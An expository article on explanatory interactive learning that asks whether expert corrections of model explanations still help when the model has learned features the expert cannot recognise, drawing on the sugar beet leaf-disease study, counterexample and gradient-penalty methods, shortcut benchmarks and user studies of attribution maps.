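# Can human feedback on a model's explanations still work when the model knows more than the expert?

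## What does it mean for a model to know more than the expert who corrects it?

In explanatory interactive learning, a machine-learning model gives an answer and an explanation for it. A person, usually a specialist in the subject, corrects the answer, the explanation or both, and a training procedure updates the model accordingly. The explanation can take any form, such as a highlighted region of an image, a list of concepts or a passage of text. Researchers developed the method because a model can score well on its test data while relying on patterns that will not hold later, and a person who checks only the answers will not notice. The method assumes that the specialist can tell a right reason from a wrong one. This assumption is fair when the specialist knows the subject better than the model does, but shakier when the model has learned patterns that no specialist knows.

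The difficulty arose in one of the method's first scientific uses. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spot disease. They sprayed plants with spores, cut small discs from the leaves and recorded them with a camera that captures many wavelengths, including some that humans can't see. Only about half of the infected discs had visible spots, and some of the others looked just like healthy leaves in an ordinary colour image.

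A plant biologist looks at one of those healthy-looking discs, which the model calls diseased. She sees no symptom, but she can confirm the answer because the laboratory's records show that the plant was sprayed. A heat map of the regions that most influenced the answer is bright on the gel around the leaf, so she can reject the model's reason at once. The biologist in the study did so by applying one general rule, that the background is always a wrong reason. The gel did reflect light differently in the two groups, so the clue was sound in the laboratory, but it would not help with a leaf in a field.

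Suppose the bright region had instead fallen on a patch of green tissue that looks like every other patch. She would know that the model's answer was right, but she could not tell whether its reason was valid. Schramowski and colleagues concede in a figure caption that, for early disease, not even an expert can be certain what a valid explanation should be.

The heat map in this example is an attribution map, an explanation that scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the answer. The gel is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails where people will use the model. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) mention watermarks in images as another example in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. The odd patch of tissue is an unfamiliar feature, which the model uses but the expert does not recognise. It may be a shortcut or a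 discovery, and she cannot tell which.

### The feedback loop and its assumptions

Training proceeds in rounds. An algorithm picks a case from a pool of unlabelled ones, preferably one the model is likely to learn a lot from. The model predicts a label, and an explanation method computes which parts of the input drove the prediction. The expert looks at the case, the label and the explanation. She corrects the label if it is wrong and marks any part of the explanation that should not count. Software turns her marks into extra training examples or into a penalty on the model's use of those parts, and the model trains again. The rounds end when the expert has answered a set number of questions or the model is good enough. An older technique called active learning uses the same loop without the explanation, so the annotator can't see how the model reaches its answers.

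Schramowski and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of a round. If the model is right for the right reasons, the expert does nothing. If it is wrong, she gives the correct label, and the procedure treats the explanation as wrong too, without asking her to correct it. The method exists for the third outcome, in which the model is right for the wrong reasons because its correct answer rests on a shortcut. Feedback on labels cannot fix this problem, since the label is already correct. *Talking Back* (2025), a survey of the ways people can answer back to AI systems, illustrates this case with an expert's statement: "I agree with the model's output, but this is not the right reason".

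The expert can judge the model's answer right or wrong and its reason right or wrong, which makes four combinations, but the loop handles only three. It has no separate treatment for a wrong answer reached on sensible grounds, such as when the model looks at the right spot and misjudges it. The loop also gives an expert facing an unfamiliar feature no way to say that she cannot tell, which is a more serious omission. If she leaves the explanation alone, the round counts as right for the right reasons.

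The formal definition of an explanation correction has the same gap. Write *w_j* for the weight that the explanation gives to part *j* of the input. The correction *C* is then the set

*C* = { *j* : |*w_j*| > 0 and the user believes part *j* to be irrelevant }.

*C* records what the expert believes, and every step that uses *C* treats a mistaken belief exactly as it treats a correct one. Schramowski and colleagues avoided this problem in their first benchmark tests by simulating annotators and assuming that the simulated corrections were correct and complete. That is a reasonable way to test whether the method works, but it gives no information about experts who are unsure.

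Teso and colleagues write that the method assumes that faithful explanations can be computed and that the user's feedback is faithful too. A faithful explanation shows what actually drove the model's answer. They point out that if the attribution map is unfaithful, the fault that the expert corrects may exist only in the map, and then her correction does not improve the model. They also consider some unfaithfulness inevitable, because people can take in only a simplified picture and because accurate explanations can take a lot of computation. Even a faithful map can be ambiguous, as in their example of a map that highlights a red sports car. The answer may depend on the presence of a car, on its being a sports car, or on its being red, and the highlighted pixels are the same in all three cases.

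The assumption about feedback is less clear, because "faithful" can mean sincere or correct. A biologist who strikes out a patch of tissue because she believes healthy-looking tissue cannot matter is sincere, but the method works only if she is also right. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that "even scientific experts do not always know the reasons for predictions" and call for research on how wrong feedback affects a model. Teso and colleagues expect wrong feedback to do more damage than a wrong label, since a correction to an explanation can convey much more information than a label.

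### Human knowledge, machine knowledge and the part outside

Saying that a model "knows" something need not be a claim about a mind. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a study of a program that learned chess by playing against itself, offers a workable definition. It defines knowledge as information that helps to solve a task, and a concept as a unit of knowledge. It then draws two overlapping circles, H for the concepts, knowledge and resulting abilities that humans have, and M for those the machine has. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. The knowledge gap that matters for corrections is M−H.

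Decent evidence suggests that the circles overlap only partly. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the program's network, although it had never seen a human game. Evidence for the part outside H is more recent and less direct. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) analyses a different network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which drive the strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. This drop shows that the human concepts become hard to find, but not whether what replaced them is knowledge.

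Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models, has mostly tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap. If they are right, an expert who reads an explanation in her own vocabulary sees mainly the part of the model that already resembles her. The position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which credits the two circles to Kim's 2022 work, predicts that even concepts that seem to sit in the overlap will turn out, on careful inspection, to differ between people and machines.

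In the sugar beet case, the biologist could not have sorted the symptomless discs by eye, and the model sorted them very well. Her correction was still sound because it came from H−M. She knew that a diagnosis has to come from the leaf, and nothing in the training data could have taught the model that. The circles make it easy to miss that a model can know more than an expert about one feature and less about another. The worth of a correction therefore depends on which feature it concerns.

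The circles also have no region for errors. The gel helped the model solve the task on the laboratory images, so a definition that ties knowledge to solving a task would count it as knowledge until someone changed the task. An unfamiliar feature lies outside H because the expert does not recognise it, but its position in the drawing does not show whether it is knowledge or an error.

### Four kinds of knowledge gap

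Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans don't have. They set computing power aside and treat the other two as one. A different division is more useful for an expert correcting explanations, because her ability to correct them depends on what she can recognise, perceive or follow.

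The gap is mildest when a model combines familiar features better than people do. In one line of play that Schut and colleagues describe, AlphaZero gives up its queen, nominally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. The sacrifice works only because an earlier move provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn and exposing the king. Chess players know all of these features. A strong player can affirm that the king's safety matters in the position and reject a feature that has no bearing on it, but she can only guess whether the model has weighed the features properly. The correction *C* gives her no way to express that doubt, because it only lets her strike out parts one at a time. Schramowski and colleagues mention that corrections could also address the ranking of parts, but their annotators only flag irrelevant ones. An attribution map on which every bright part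 is familiar may therefore reassure her more than it should.

Other features are visible but have no name. A network might respond to a particular texture in leaf tissue that plant pathologists have looked at for a century without singling it out. This makes the sports car problem worse. With the car, the expert can list the candidates (car, sports car, red) and ask which one counts, but she can't list a property that has no name. She can confirm that the model is looking in a sensible place, or reject a place that could not matter, but she has to guess what the model picks up there. The position paper on vocabulary proposes inventing new words for such concepts. Schut and colleagues also suggest that a truly new concept may require a new term, because any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas that people already have.

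A model can also use signals that no human can perceive. The camera in the sugar beet study records light from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, but people see little above about 700. Once the biologist's rule had steered the model away from the gel, it relied mainly on wavelengths beyond the red, green and blue of an ordinary photograph. To make these signals visible to her, Schramowski and colleagues plotted the reflectance of healthy and diseased tissue as curves and split an attribution map into four bands of wavelength. She can confirm that a signal comes from the tissue and reject one that comes from the gel, but it is harder for her to judge whether an invisible signal inside the tissue marks the fungus. The infected plants had spent 48 hours in plastic bags at full humidity, while the healthy discs came from plants that the study describes as untreated. If nobody bagged those plants, a lingering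 effect of the humidity could separate the two groups as well as the gel did, and a rule that permits the whole leaf would not exclude it. Schramowski and colleagues report no such effect, but the map would not reveal one.

Some conclusions have no short justification. In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that surprised both Lee and the commentators. Google DeepMind (2025) says that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used and that even Go experts did not realise at the time how good it was. Everyone could see the move and knew the rules, but nobody at the board had a reason for it that was short enough to state. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which supplies solutions with annotated errors for research on oversight, describes a similar problem outside games. It says that verifying an AI system's solution is often difficult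 even for domain experts, and that an AI agent that relies on rules of thumb may struggle to explain how it decided. An expert in this position can affirm or reject individual steps if she gets to see them, and in a game she can wait for the result, but she has to guess whether the reasoning as a whole is sound. A short explanation will not solve this problem, because it has to leave out much of what drove the answer.

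### The dispute over what a correction is worth

On one view, a correction carries information only if the expert knows better than the model. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, makes a similar argument about grading explanation methods by how well they match features that experts chose. Models already outplay every human at Go and chess, so explanations grounded in human choices cannot help anyone understand how they do it. Experts also miss predictive features that networks are good at finding. Harbecke was writing about evaluation, but the argument has more force when applied to training, because a poor correction takes something out of the model instead of just giving a method the wrong grade. An expert who removes whatever she does not recognise shrinks M towards its overlap with H, and if she is thorough, the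 model ends up knowing only what she already knew.

Defenders of feedback reply that the expert does not need to know the right reason. Schramowski and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method that the user can be unsure of the right reason, and they suggest that in sciences like theirs, removing wrong reasons may be preferable to prescribing right ones. The expert can also learn from the model. The four grandmasters who worked with Schut and colleagues found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its examples than before. She may also be able to test the model's claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) is a paper on scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to keep human supervision accurate on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. It points out that, under a suitable protocol, someone who cannot reproduce a computation may still be able to check the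 resulting claim. It also warns that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how the expert interprets it, so she may verify the right claim and still come away with an interpretation that someone else chose for her.

An expert's rejection of an unfamiliar feature is evidence about whether it is a shortcut or a discovery only if she rejects the two kinds at different rates. In an invented example, 30 of 100 unfamiliar features are shortcuts and 70 are discoveries, though nobody knows the real proportions. If she rejects both kinds at the same rate, 70% of her rejections are discoveries, as they would be if she chose at random. If she instead rejects 60% of the shortcuts and 20% of the discoveries, she rejects 18 shortcuts and 14 discoveries, so the probability that a rejected feature is a shortcut rises from 30% to 56%. In general, her rejection multiplies the odds that a feature is a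 shortcut by the ratio of her rejection rate for shortcuts to her rejection rate for discoveries, which is three in this example.

She achieved this without knowing better than the model in every area, so the sceptical claim is too strong as it stands. She only needs to reject shortcuts and discoveries at different rates. But the loop acts on every correction it receives, and in this example it would remove 14 discoveries along with 18 shortcuts, which may or may not be worthwhile. For the gel, the biologist was much more likely to reject a shortcut than a discovery, because she knew where a diagnosis has to come from. For a patch of symptomless tissue that stands out only at 900 nanometres, she is probably about as likely to reject a discovery as a shortcut, and that won't change until she has some way of finding out what the patch is.

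## How does a correction change the model when the expert is right?

The plant biologist was right to reject the gel. Her verdict was about a region of some pictures, and the training procedure had to turn it into changes to the neural network's weights. Researchers mainly do this by changing either the training data or the quantity that training minimises.

### Changing the data

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) use the expert's corrections to add training data. When the model gives the right label for a wrong reason, their procedure, CAIPI, makes copies of the example, which they call counterexamples. Each copy keeps the label, but software replaces the part that the expert rejected with random values, an alternative value, or the same part from another training example of the same class. CAIPI makes *c* copies for each rejected part, so a correction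 that rejects five parts adds 5*c* examples to the training set. A model that still relies on the rejected part will get many of these counterexamples wrong.

Replacing the gel with random values would have destroyed the clue, but replacing it with gel from another infected disc would have left the clue in place, because gel from different infected discs looks much the same.

A classifier with only two features shows why counterexamples work. Its score is

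*f* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + *b*,

and a positive score means "diseased". Let φ₁ be a real symptom and φ₂ a shortcut. In an invented training set, one diseased case has the values (1, 1) and one healthy case has (−1, −1). A maximum-margin classifier, the type that Teso and Kersting use in their own illustration, must give the diseased case a score of at least 1 and the healthy case a score of at most −1. Among all the weights that manage this, it takes those with the smallest sum of squares. With *b* at zero, both demands reduce to *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 1, and the solution is *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5. The data contain no ground for preferring the symptom to the shortcut, so each gets half the weight.

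Now the expert rejects φ₂. Software copies the diseased case, changes its second value to −1 and keeps the label. The old weights give this copy a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is too low, so the copy adds a new constraint, *w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities shows that *w*₁ must be at least 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, so this one counterexample is enough to remove the shortcut.

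Teso and Kersting give the general version. Suppose two counterexamples made from the same case differ only in φ₂, by some nonzero amount *d*, and both lie exactly on the margin. Their scores are then equal, so *w*₂*d* = 0 and *w*₂ must be zero. In a real dataset, many counterexamples lie off the margin and other examples pull the weights elsewhere, so the counterexamples push *w*₂ towards zero but don't guarantee that it gets there.

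The effect of a correction also depends on the type of model. Teso and Kersting used tiny coloured images in which the four corner pixels share a colour exactly when the three pixels at the top middle all differ. Labels cannot show which of these two rules the model should learn, but corrections should be able to. A standard maximum-margin classifier, which spreads its weight over many features, hardly responded to the counterexamples and went on learning both rules. A variant that favours a few non-zero weights moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported. The feedback was equally good in both cases, so correct feedback is not enough if the model is poorly suited to the rule the expert has in mind.

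### Changing the loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the data alone and add a penalty to the loss, the number that training drives down. Their loss is

*L* = Σ_n Σ_k (−*y_nk* log *ŷ_nk*) + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( *A_nd* · ∂/∂*x_nd* Σ_k log *ŷ_nk* )² + λ₂ Σ_i *θ_i*².

The index *n* runs over the training examples, *k* over the classes and *d* over the parts of the input, such as pixels. *y_nk* is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ_nk* is the probability the network assigns to that class. The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The last sum keeps the network's parameters *θ_i* small, a common precaution against overfitting.

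The middle term applies the expert's correction. She sets *A_nd* to 1 if part *d* should be irrelevant to example *n*, and to 0 if she has no objection to it. The derivative with respect to *x_nd* measures how much the network's log probabilities, summed over the classes, would change if that part of the input changed slightly. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally. Where *A_nd* is 0, the product is 0, so the term does not limit how strongly the network depends on that part. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

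In a two-feature classifier that converts its score into probabilities, the derivative with respect to φ₂ equals *w*₂ times a factor that depends on the model's confidence. Penalising the square of that derivative shrinks *w*₂ without any new examples. This method needs usable derivatives, which models such as decision trees don't have, whereas counterexamples work with any model that learns from data.

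Ross and colleagues chose to penalize use of the marked parts rather than delete them because human masks can be imprecise. Under a penalty, the network can still use a marked part if the labels support it strongly enough. If the penalty's weight, λ₁, is too small, the network keeps using the shortcut. If it is too large, the penalty outweighs the labels and the network's answers become guesses. The usual method of choosing the value with the best accuracy on held-out data can fail here, because held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut and the most accurate network may still use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the answer term and the reason term are about equally large.

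### Penalising wrong reasons or rewarding right ones

An expert who knows the right reason could point to it, and training could then make the model depend on it more. Ross and colleagues decided against this because even a relevant part of the input should often have a small gradient when a case is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, get round the problem by comparing ranks. Their network answers questions about photographs. For a subset of the questions, earlier researchers had shown people a blurred photograph and let them sharpen regions until they could answer, which recorded the regions that people needed. HINT calculates the importance α of each region to the correct answer, again from gradients, and finds every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite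 order from the people. The loss is

*L* = Σ |α(*r*′) − α(*r*)| + λ *L*_task,

where the sum covers the misranked pairs, *r* is the region that people considered more important, *r*′ is the other one, and *L*_task is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. Minimising it brings the network's ranking closer to the human one.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on a benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test. The usual answer to "What sport is this?" might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test, so a network that has learned to answer without using the picture does badly. Accuracy rose by 7 points to 46.7% when HINT used human maps for about 6% of the data.

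The human reasons probably did not produce that gain. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports that HINT, when rerun, reached a test accuracy of 48.2% with the human maps, 48.0% with irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random ones. A second method from the same family showed the same pattern. Something about the extra training must have helped, but whether the regions were right made no difference on this benchmark. An improvement after corrections is therefore weak evidence that the network learned what the expert meant, unless meaningless corrections were also tried and helped less.

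Rewards also require more knowledge from the expert, because she has to know where the right evidence is, and in the early stages of a disease she may not. A reward also doesn't prevent the network from using other evidence. The network could depend more on the leaf, as she asked, and still use the gel.

### Experiments with a planted shortcut

To see whether corrections work, researchers often plant a shortcut in the data, so they know what a correct expert would reject. Teso and Kersting placed a grey patch in a random corner of every picture in fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The shade of the patch depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures.

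Without corrections, a simple neural network reached about 97% accuracy in training and 48% in the test. Adding one counterexample with a randomised patch for each training picture raised test accuracy to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The loss function of Ross and colleagues also gave 85%. Training accuracy fell, to 89% with the loss function, as one would expect if the network had stopped relying on the patch, which always indicates the right answer in training.

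*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on the same three image datasets. Four of the methods penalise wrong reasons and differ in how they compute the explanation they penalise. The other two are HINT and counterexamples. The datasets were handwritten digits and fashion-MNIST, both with planted patches, and photographs of skin lesions from a medical archive. The lesion photographs already contained a shortcut, because some lesions had coloured patches on the skin beside them. Software supplied correct masks for the training images.

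| Training | Digits, test accuracy | Fashion, test accuracy | Skin lesions, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |
| Shortcut, no correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients (Ross and colleagues) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on a coarser attribution map (RRR-G) | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on influence functions (RBR) | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
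| Penalty on contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward for right regions (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

Every method recovered most or all of the lost accuracy on the digits. On the clothing, the gradient penalty recovered all of it and counterexamples nearly all, but HINT recovered none. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region was too weak to overcome the patch.

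No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions, although the test images had no coloured patches. One possible reason is that the photographs contain shortcuts besides the patches, which were the only one Friedrich and colleagues knew of when they started. The correction may also have been incomplete. In a supplementary test that included benign images with patches, the uncorrected network scored 93.0%, compared with 88.4% without them. With the gradient penalty, the network scored 94.2% with patches and 88.1% without. Friedrich and colleagues take the higher scores with patches as a sign that the networks still used them to some extent.

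The number of corrections needed is more encouraging. With the gradient penalty, a few dozen masks were enough to overcome the planted patch, though it took considerably more counterexamples to do the same. Ross and colleagues found something similar with images like the coloured ones above. They needed about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, to make a network switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule. When every batch of training examples included some with masks, they needed only 50, which a specialist could draw.

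These conditions were favourable, however. For the planted-patch datasets, Friedrich and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by measuring the network's accuracy on test images where the shortcut could not help, and someone facing a real shortcut may have no such images. They also tested faulty feedback and checked the corrected networks with other explanation methods, and both tests raise separate problems.

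### The sugar beet network

In the sugar beet study, nobody had planted the shortcut. Schramowski and colleagues recorded each disc on up to five consecutive days, which gave them 2,410 images, 504 of healthy discs and 1,906 of infected ones. They put all images of a disc in either the training data or the test data, so that a network could not score well by memorising individual discs. A network trained on ordinary colour images reached 89% accuracy, and one trained on the full range of wavelengths reached 99%. Both figures are the average of the network's accuracy on healthy discs and its accuracy on infected discs.

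A score of 99% was suspicious because half the infected discs had no visible spots. Schramowski and colleagues grouped similar attribution maps and found that the full-spectrum network had two strategies. It relied on large areas of the leaf for healthy discs and on the nutrient agar gel for infected ones, even when the infected leaf had obvious spots.

The masks were easy to produce because the biologist had ruled that the background is always a wrong reason. For every image, *A* was 0 on the leaf and 1 everywhere else. Schramowski and colleagues also changed the loss to penalise gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which represents larger patterns than single pixels, and to weight the classes to make up for the shortage of healthy discs.

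After retraining, the full-spectrum network's maps lay entirely on the leaf. For infected discs, they often highlighted small areas, including the disease spots that the network had largely ignored before. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. The colour network was harder to correct. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 without completely stopping it from using the background. They think this is because leaf tissue shows less information about disease in visible light, so the colour network had less to use instead.

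The interaction was simulated. The biologist examined the finished network's maps and stated her rule, and software then applied it to all the images. She did not go through rounds of cases and corrections, as the method describes. Every disc lay on gel, so there was also no test set without the shortcut. Schramowski and colleagues therefore painted over the background of the test images with a single value. With the background's average as that value, the uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. With the whole image's average, the uncorrected network fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%.

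The corrected network depended less on the gel. But if it had ignored the background altogether, painting over the background would have left the score at 95%. The remaining loss means that either some dependence survived or the artificial images disturbed the network in some other way. These figures don't measure how it would perform in a field.

The infected discs without symptoms matter most for the knowledge gap. Schramowski and colleagues state that the corrected network could still classify them, but they give no separate score. The overall figures give a rough minimum. An average of 95% over the two groups means that the network recognised at least 90% of the infected discs. Even if all its misses were among the half without symptoms, it recognised at least 80% of those. On the painted backgrounds, the same calculation gives minimums of only 48% and 28%. So the corrected network probably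 found something in leaves that look healthy, but the evidence is weaker where the gel could not help.

It is also unclear whether a drop from 99% to 95% counts as a loss. The gel's signal was real, so the biologist's correction would make the classifier worse for a laboratory that only wanted to sort discs on agar. Whether such a correction helps depends on the model's purpose, and an expert can be right about that purpose even when the model has learned more about the images.

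A more recent study on photographs of people has the same difficulty with its test data. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) wanted a network to label people as male or female without relying on their surroundings. Instead of asking experts to mark the images, they used outlines of the person that came with the photographs, and they ran the experiments with corrections on a small image network. They tried counterexamples, the gradient penalty and a combination of both, in 22 configurations.

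The background's share of the attribution dropped from 74% to as little as 49%. Accuracy started at 74.6% and fell in 20 of the 22 configurations. In the best result, 75.4%, the network classified about two more of the 257 test images correctly. Satriani and colleagues also report fairer errors, and they single out one configuration in which women's share of the mistakes fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But the network misclassified more women than before in that configuration, because the total error rate rose from 25% to 34%.

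As with the sugar beets, the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. Surroundings that correlate with gender in one set probably do so in the other, so a network that stops using them will score lower on the test even if it would do better elsewhere. On most measures, corrections helped more when they concerned pictures that the network had classified correctly and confidently than when they concerned pictures it was uncertain about. Active learning normally prioritizes uncertain cases, but a model that has learned a reliable shortcut will often be confident, so uncertain cases may be the wrong place to look for the shortcut.

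### How far negative knowledge reaches

The biologist could not say what would be a valid reason for calling a symptomless disc diseased, yet her correction improved the network. This is the main argument for optimism about feedback from experts who know less than the model, because they only need to know some of the things that cannot be the reason. Friedrich and colleagues add that ruling out wrong reasons should usually be easier than identifying the right one, because the irrelevant part of an image is on average much larger than the relevant part.

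The effect of a rejection depends on how much it rules out. Without corrections, the network that Ross and colleagues trained on the coloured images always learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule, and when they ruled out both, it could only guess. With masks that ruled out everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masks that ruled out only the corners reduced accuracy until the training set was large enough, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

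Both masks consist only of rejections, but a mask that rejects everything except the corners also shows where the answer is. The biologist's mask did the same by rejecting everything except the leaf. She did not know the sign of early disease, but she knew it was in the leaf. Experts will not always know even that much, so the sugar beet study supports the argument less than it first appears to.

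The expert had nothing more to reject inside the leaf, and no mask drawn on the image could separate traces of the fungus from traces of the plastic bags in the same pixels. Ross and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that a user may find it hard to say which input features to mark when single features mean nothing to her.

A rejection also doesn't determine what the model will use instead. Ross and colleagues use this fact in a method for cases in which nobody knows the right reason. They train a network, mark the parts of the input with the largest gradients as irrelevant, train a new network that is penalised for relying on those parts, and repeat. This produces a series of networks that give similar answers for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. On digits with a planted patch, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, though some of the later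 networks went back to using the patch. Choosing is hard because several of the networks may do well on data from the same source, so their accuracy on that data can't show which one uses the right reason. The expert has to recognise the good reason or have grounds for rejecting all the others.

When Friedrich and colleagues penalised a network for relying on coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions, the new attribution maps highlighted the dark corners that some of the photographs have. This revealed a shortcut they had not known about. They could reject it too, because a dark corner of a photograph obviously has nothing to do with cancer. If the network had instead started relying on an odd texture within the lesion, the maps would have looked like an improvement.

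## Can people notice a wrong reason they were not looking for?

In the experiments with planted shortcuts, software supplied the corrections, using information it already had about the patch. A real expert has to notice a problem in an explanation before she can correct it. This was easy for the biologist in the sugar beet study, because the implausibly high accuracy was a reason to look for a shortcut, and anyone can recognise gel once a map highlights it.

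In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations would show an engineer that a network is defective when she hasn't been told about the defect. She receives a finished network that detects knee arthritis on X-rays, and a hospital plans to use it. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

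### Networks with a known fault

Adebayo and colleagues built faulty networks on purpose. The networks estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, graded arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, or told ten dog breeds apart. The researchers added a signal to the training images of one class, which was either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as faulty if adding the signal to images of other classes switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. It counted as normal if none of the signals did so more than 10% of the time. The researchers therefore knew which networks used a shortcut, and could check whether the explanations revealed it.

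They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was the attribution map, which they computed in four ways. The second, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The third ranks the training images by their influence on the network's answer to a new image.

They compared attribution maps using a measure of how similar two pictures look. They read scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The scores below are for the hand X-rays and the simplest kind of map, which uses plain gradients.

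The measure for a known signal is how closely the faulty network's map of an image containing the signal matches an ideal map that highlights only the signal. It was 0.65 for the tag and 0.21 for the blur. Someone who suspects the tag can therefore confirm it by inspecting a tagged image, but this probably wouldn't work for the blur.

To test whether maps can reveal a signal the user doesn't know about, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that a faulty and a normal network produce for images without the signal. If the maps look alike, nothing in them will alert the user. For the tag, the similarity score was 0.37 with plain gradients and 0.75 with guided backpropagation, a method that keeps only positive contributions as it traces an answer back to the pixels. They conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal, but 0.37 is weak similarity on their own scale, so the plain-gradient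 maps did differ. It is hard to say whether the tag contributed to that difference, because the maps of two normal networks would also differ somewhat, and they give no score for such a pair.

The false-alarm measure compares the maps that a normal and a faulty network produce for the same image containing the signal. It was 0.51 for the tag. A variant that compares the normal network's map with the ideal tag-only map gave 0.56, which is more worrying because it is not far below the 0.65 for networks that did rely on the tag. For the dog breeds, the normal networks' maps resembled the tag-only map slightly more than the faulty networks' maps did (0.76 versus 0.71). An expert who corrects a network based on such a map may be trying to remove a shortcut that the network never used.

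Concept explanations raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected all but the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks. TCAV tests only for concepts that the user supplies images of, so it will not reveal the tag to a user who has not thought of it.

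The ranking of training images has the same weakness. A tagged test image brought up more tagged training images if the network was faulty, but the user would have to choose a tagged image and notice what the results had in common. A common check on such rankings, which counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, even gave the faulty networks better scores than the normal ones.

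### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Similarity scores can't show what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. They assigned each person at random to one of two groups and told only one group about possible shortcuts. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, in most cases with explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These were the median ratings:

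| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who were not warned did not conclusively reject the faulty networks, whichever kind of explanation they used. Among those who were warned, only the participants using concept explanations conclusively rejected them, with a median of 2.

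The explanations were of some use, however. People who saw them gave the faulty networks a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions. Those shown influential training images may have been distrustful in general, since they also gave the normal networks a 3. But unwarned participants who saw attribution maps or concepts rated the normal networks a point higher than the faulty ones, so some of them probably noticed something. A hospital that takes doubts seriously might take a second look at a network rated 3, but the rating doesn't show what to correct.

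The study offers little evidence about domain experts. Adebayo and colleagues recorded the participants' experience with machine learning, but not how much they knew about dogs. About half had trained a model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. No participant had to judge an X-ray. A radiologist would know that a tag has no bearing on a child's age, but she might also be so used to tags that she ignores them. Adebayo and colleagues also tested only image networks, using explanation methods from 2018 or earlier. The results don't show whether today's explanations would help a specialist, but the reasons for the failure don't depend much on who is looking at the explanations.

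### Why the shortcut stays out of sight

Each explanation covers one case. If that case lacks the shortcut, the network has to use something else, and the explanation may look normal. Suppose the shortcut is a tag that appears in 1% of the images, and an expert inspects 50 explanations chosen at random. She has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of seeing at least one tagged image. She would need about 300 explanations to raise that chance to 95%, and she would still have to recognise the tag as the problem.

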